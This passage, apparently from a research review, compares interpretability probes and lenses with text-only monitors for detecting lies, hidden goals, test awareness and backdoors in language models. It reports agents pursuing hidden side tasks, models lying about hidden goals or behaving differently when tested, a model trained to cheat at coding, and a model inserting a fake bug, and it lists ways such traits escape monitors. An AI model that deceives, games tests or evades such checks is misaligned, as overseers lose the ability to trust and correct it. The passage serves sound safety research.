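A probe that finds lies may be unnecessary if someone could find them by reading the transcript. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text showed whether the final reply was false, for example because it contradicted an earlier message. They then tested the probes on agents given both an ordinary task and a hidden side task.

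After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In one set of environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. In another set, the AUROCs were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probe's main advantage is that it was orders of magnitude cheaper to run than the language models.

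The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or its reasoning. The activations can carry information from the system prompt, which presumably included the side task. But information about the side task isn't enough for the probe to do well. It also had to detect when the agent started on the task, because earlier steps counted as innocent.

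In a second experiment, two models with different hidden goals both denied having a particular goal that only one of them had. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not identify the lies from the text. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials.

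This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe can detect something that no reader of the text could. It also contradicts earlier work by Alan Cooney and colleagues, which found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues. However, the lying model had trained on the goal it was denying, so the probe might be responding to familiarity with the goal rather than to lying. Researchers could test this by running the probe on a model that had learned just as much about the goal, but as somebody else's.

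A text-only baseline also leaves out the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens, which outsiders can often see. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that, in models that answer questions about images, these probabilities revealed about as much about the object being asked about as a tuned-lens readout of comparable size, but less about other objects in the image. In the backdoor study, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method until the researchers trained the model to remove the trace. A claim that activations reveal something extra should therefore be tested against both the text and the output probabilities.

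### Recognising a test

Models sometimes behave well because they detect that they are being tested, so researchers would like to measure this awareness. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to score it. They took the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe", and averaged the difference over the middle layers.

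Researchers applied the lens score to audits of Claude Opus 4.6, where no one had planted the trait and the true answer was unknown. In place of the true answer, they used labels from another method, which turns activations into written descriptions and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. Both methods read the same activations, so they could share errors.

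Cases this rare are hard to find even with a good score. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary positions would catch about 86 of the 198 and produce about 4,700 false alarms.

Two further experiments support the score. Steering the model towards "test" or "ordinary conversation" moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of prompts. Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests lowered the score on all eleven sets, and the drop was significant on eight. Because the rewriting kept the task the same, this is a better comparison than one between tests and real conversations. However, the rewriting removed visible signs of testing from the text, so a classifier that read only the prompt might also have detected the difference.

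Role-play is a likely confound. Elsewhere in the same work, "fictional" often ranked high when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character, and a model can represent its role as fictional without representing the conversation as a test.

### Suspicion, confirmation and absence

The same readout can be useful for one purpose and nearly useless for another. How much a result should change an auditor's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the trait is present:

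$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{trait})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{no trait})}$$

An alarm from the probe that detected lies about hidden goals multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.94/0.03, or about 31. If one denial in a thousand is a lie, an alarm raises the probability of a lie from 0.1% to only about 3%. If the auditor already puts that probability at 50%, the same alarm raises it to 97%.

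Readouts are useful for finding leads, because a false lead usually wastes only the time it takes to investigate. A lens that suggests whales is useful even if it also suggests Houston, since the auditor can try prompts about both. Keeping the lists short enough to check matters more than keeping them free of false leads.

A positive finding requires more evidence. The auditor should show that the signal is missing from a model with the same training but without the trait, and that it persists when the topic, wording and role change. The readout should also lead to a prediction that someone can check without using the readout, such as which phrase will activate a backdoor. If removing the direction changes the behaviour in the predicted way, the result also supports the claim that the model uses that direction.

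Certifying that a trait is absent is the hardest of the three. If the probe for hidden goals catches 94% of lies, then getting no alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.06/0.97, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 6%. But if the audited model has an unfamiliar kind of secret, and the probe catches only 20% of lies about it, getting no alarm lowers the probability from 50% to just 45%. Tests on planted traits measure how often a method misses only the kinds of traits that researchers thought to plant.

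An empty readout can have many causes other than a harmless model:

- The model may not retrieve the secret on the auditor's prompts, as when it simply refuses to answer.
- The trait may appear only in certain tasks, such as coding.
- The trait may have no single word for the lens to show, as with complying with harmful requests.
- Someone may have trained the trace away.
- The behaviour may bypass what the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might do so.

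A low cosine with a known bad direction is weak evidence that a model isn't misaligned, because different training data can produce nearly orthogonal misalignment directions, and noise lowers the cosine further. Several monitors that flag nothing are not much better evidence than one if they all miss the same kinds of misalignment.

When a probe fails, researchers can test whether the activations lacked the information or the probe's direction didn't transfer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trains a fresh probe on half of each test set and scores it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds where the original failed, the activations did contain the information. But this test requires examples already labelled as lies, which an auditor trying to rule out an unknown trait doesn't have.

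### From planted traits to ordinary ones

Planted traits are easier to find than traits that arise in ordinary training, partly because researchers usually plant them in one short round of fine-tuning with few other purposes. In the backdoor study, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. A real attacker might poison a tiny fraction of a large dataset, and the largest changes in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Cywiński and colleagues also expect that naturally arising secrets may be spread more widely through a model's activations.

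Planted traits can also be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to hide them. For example, fine-tuning one model to avoid its forbidden word strongly suppressed that word's token, which is what a vocabulary readout is meant to detect. An unwanted trait that a model picked up by accident might not be hidden in this way.

The cheating model was trained more like an ordinary model, since it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning in real coding environments. But it had first been trained on invented documents about cheating, and the lens already showed the suspicious words at that stage. This case therefore doesn't show whether the lens would detect cheating that a model had discovered on its own.

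Gurnee and colleagues also give examples from audits of Claude Opus 4.6, where nobody had planted anything. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception. These cases suggest that the lens can pick up natural misbehaviour. But the researchers selected the examples, which don't show how often "fake" appears when a model is working honestly.

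A better test would use natural lies that researchers can label without looking inside the model. If a model gives one answer when the prompt pressures it and the opposite answer without that pressure, Hollinsworth and colleagues treat the first answer as something the model believes is false. They report that their probes detect such lies about politically sensitive topics in well-known open models that no researcher had trained to lie.

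The same design could supply the controls that the Taiwan pilot lacked, because each lie would have a matching true answer from the same model on the same topic. The true answer would come without the pressure, though, so a probe might detect the pressure instead of the lie. A fair test would also include true answers given under pressure, for example to questions on the same topic where the pressure doesn't change the model's answer. Researchers could then compare a probe's rates of misses and false alarms in tests with these natural lies and in tests with planted ones. They could also plant one trait in, for example, 50%, 5% and 0.5% of the training data to find out how quickly detection gets worse as the trait becomes rarer.
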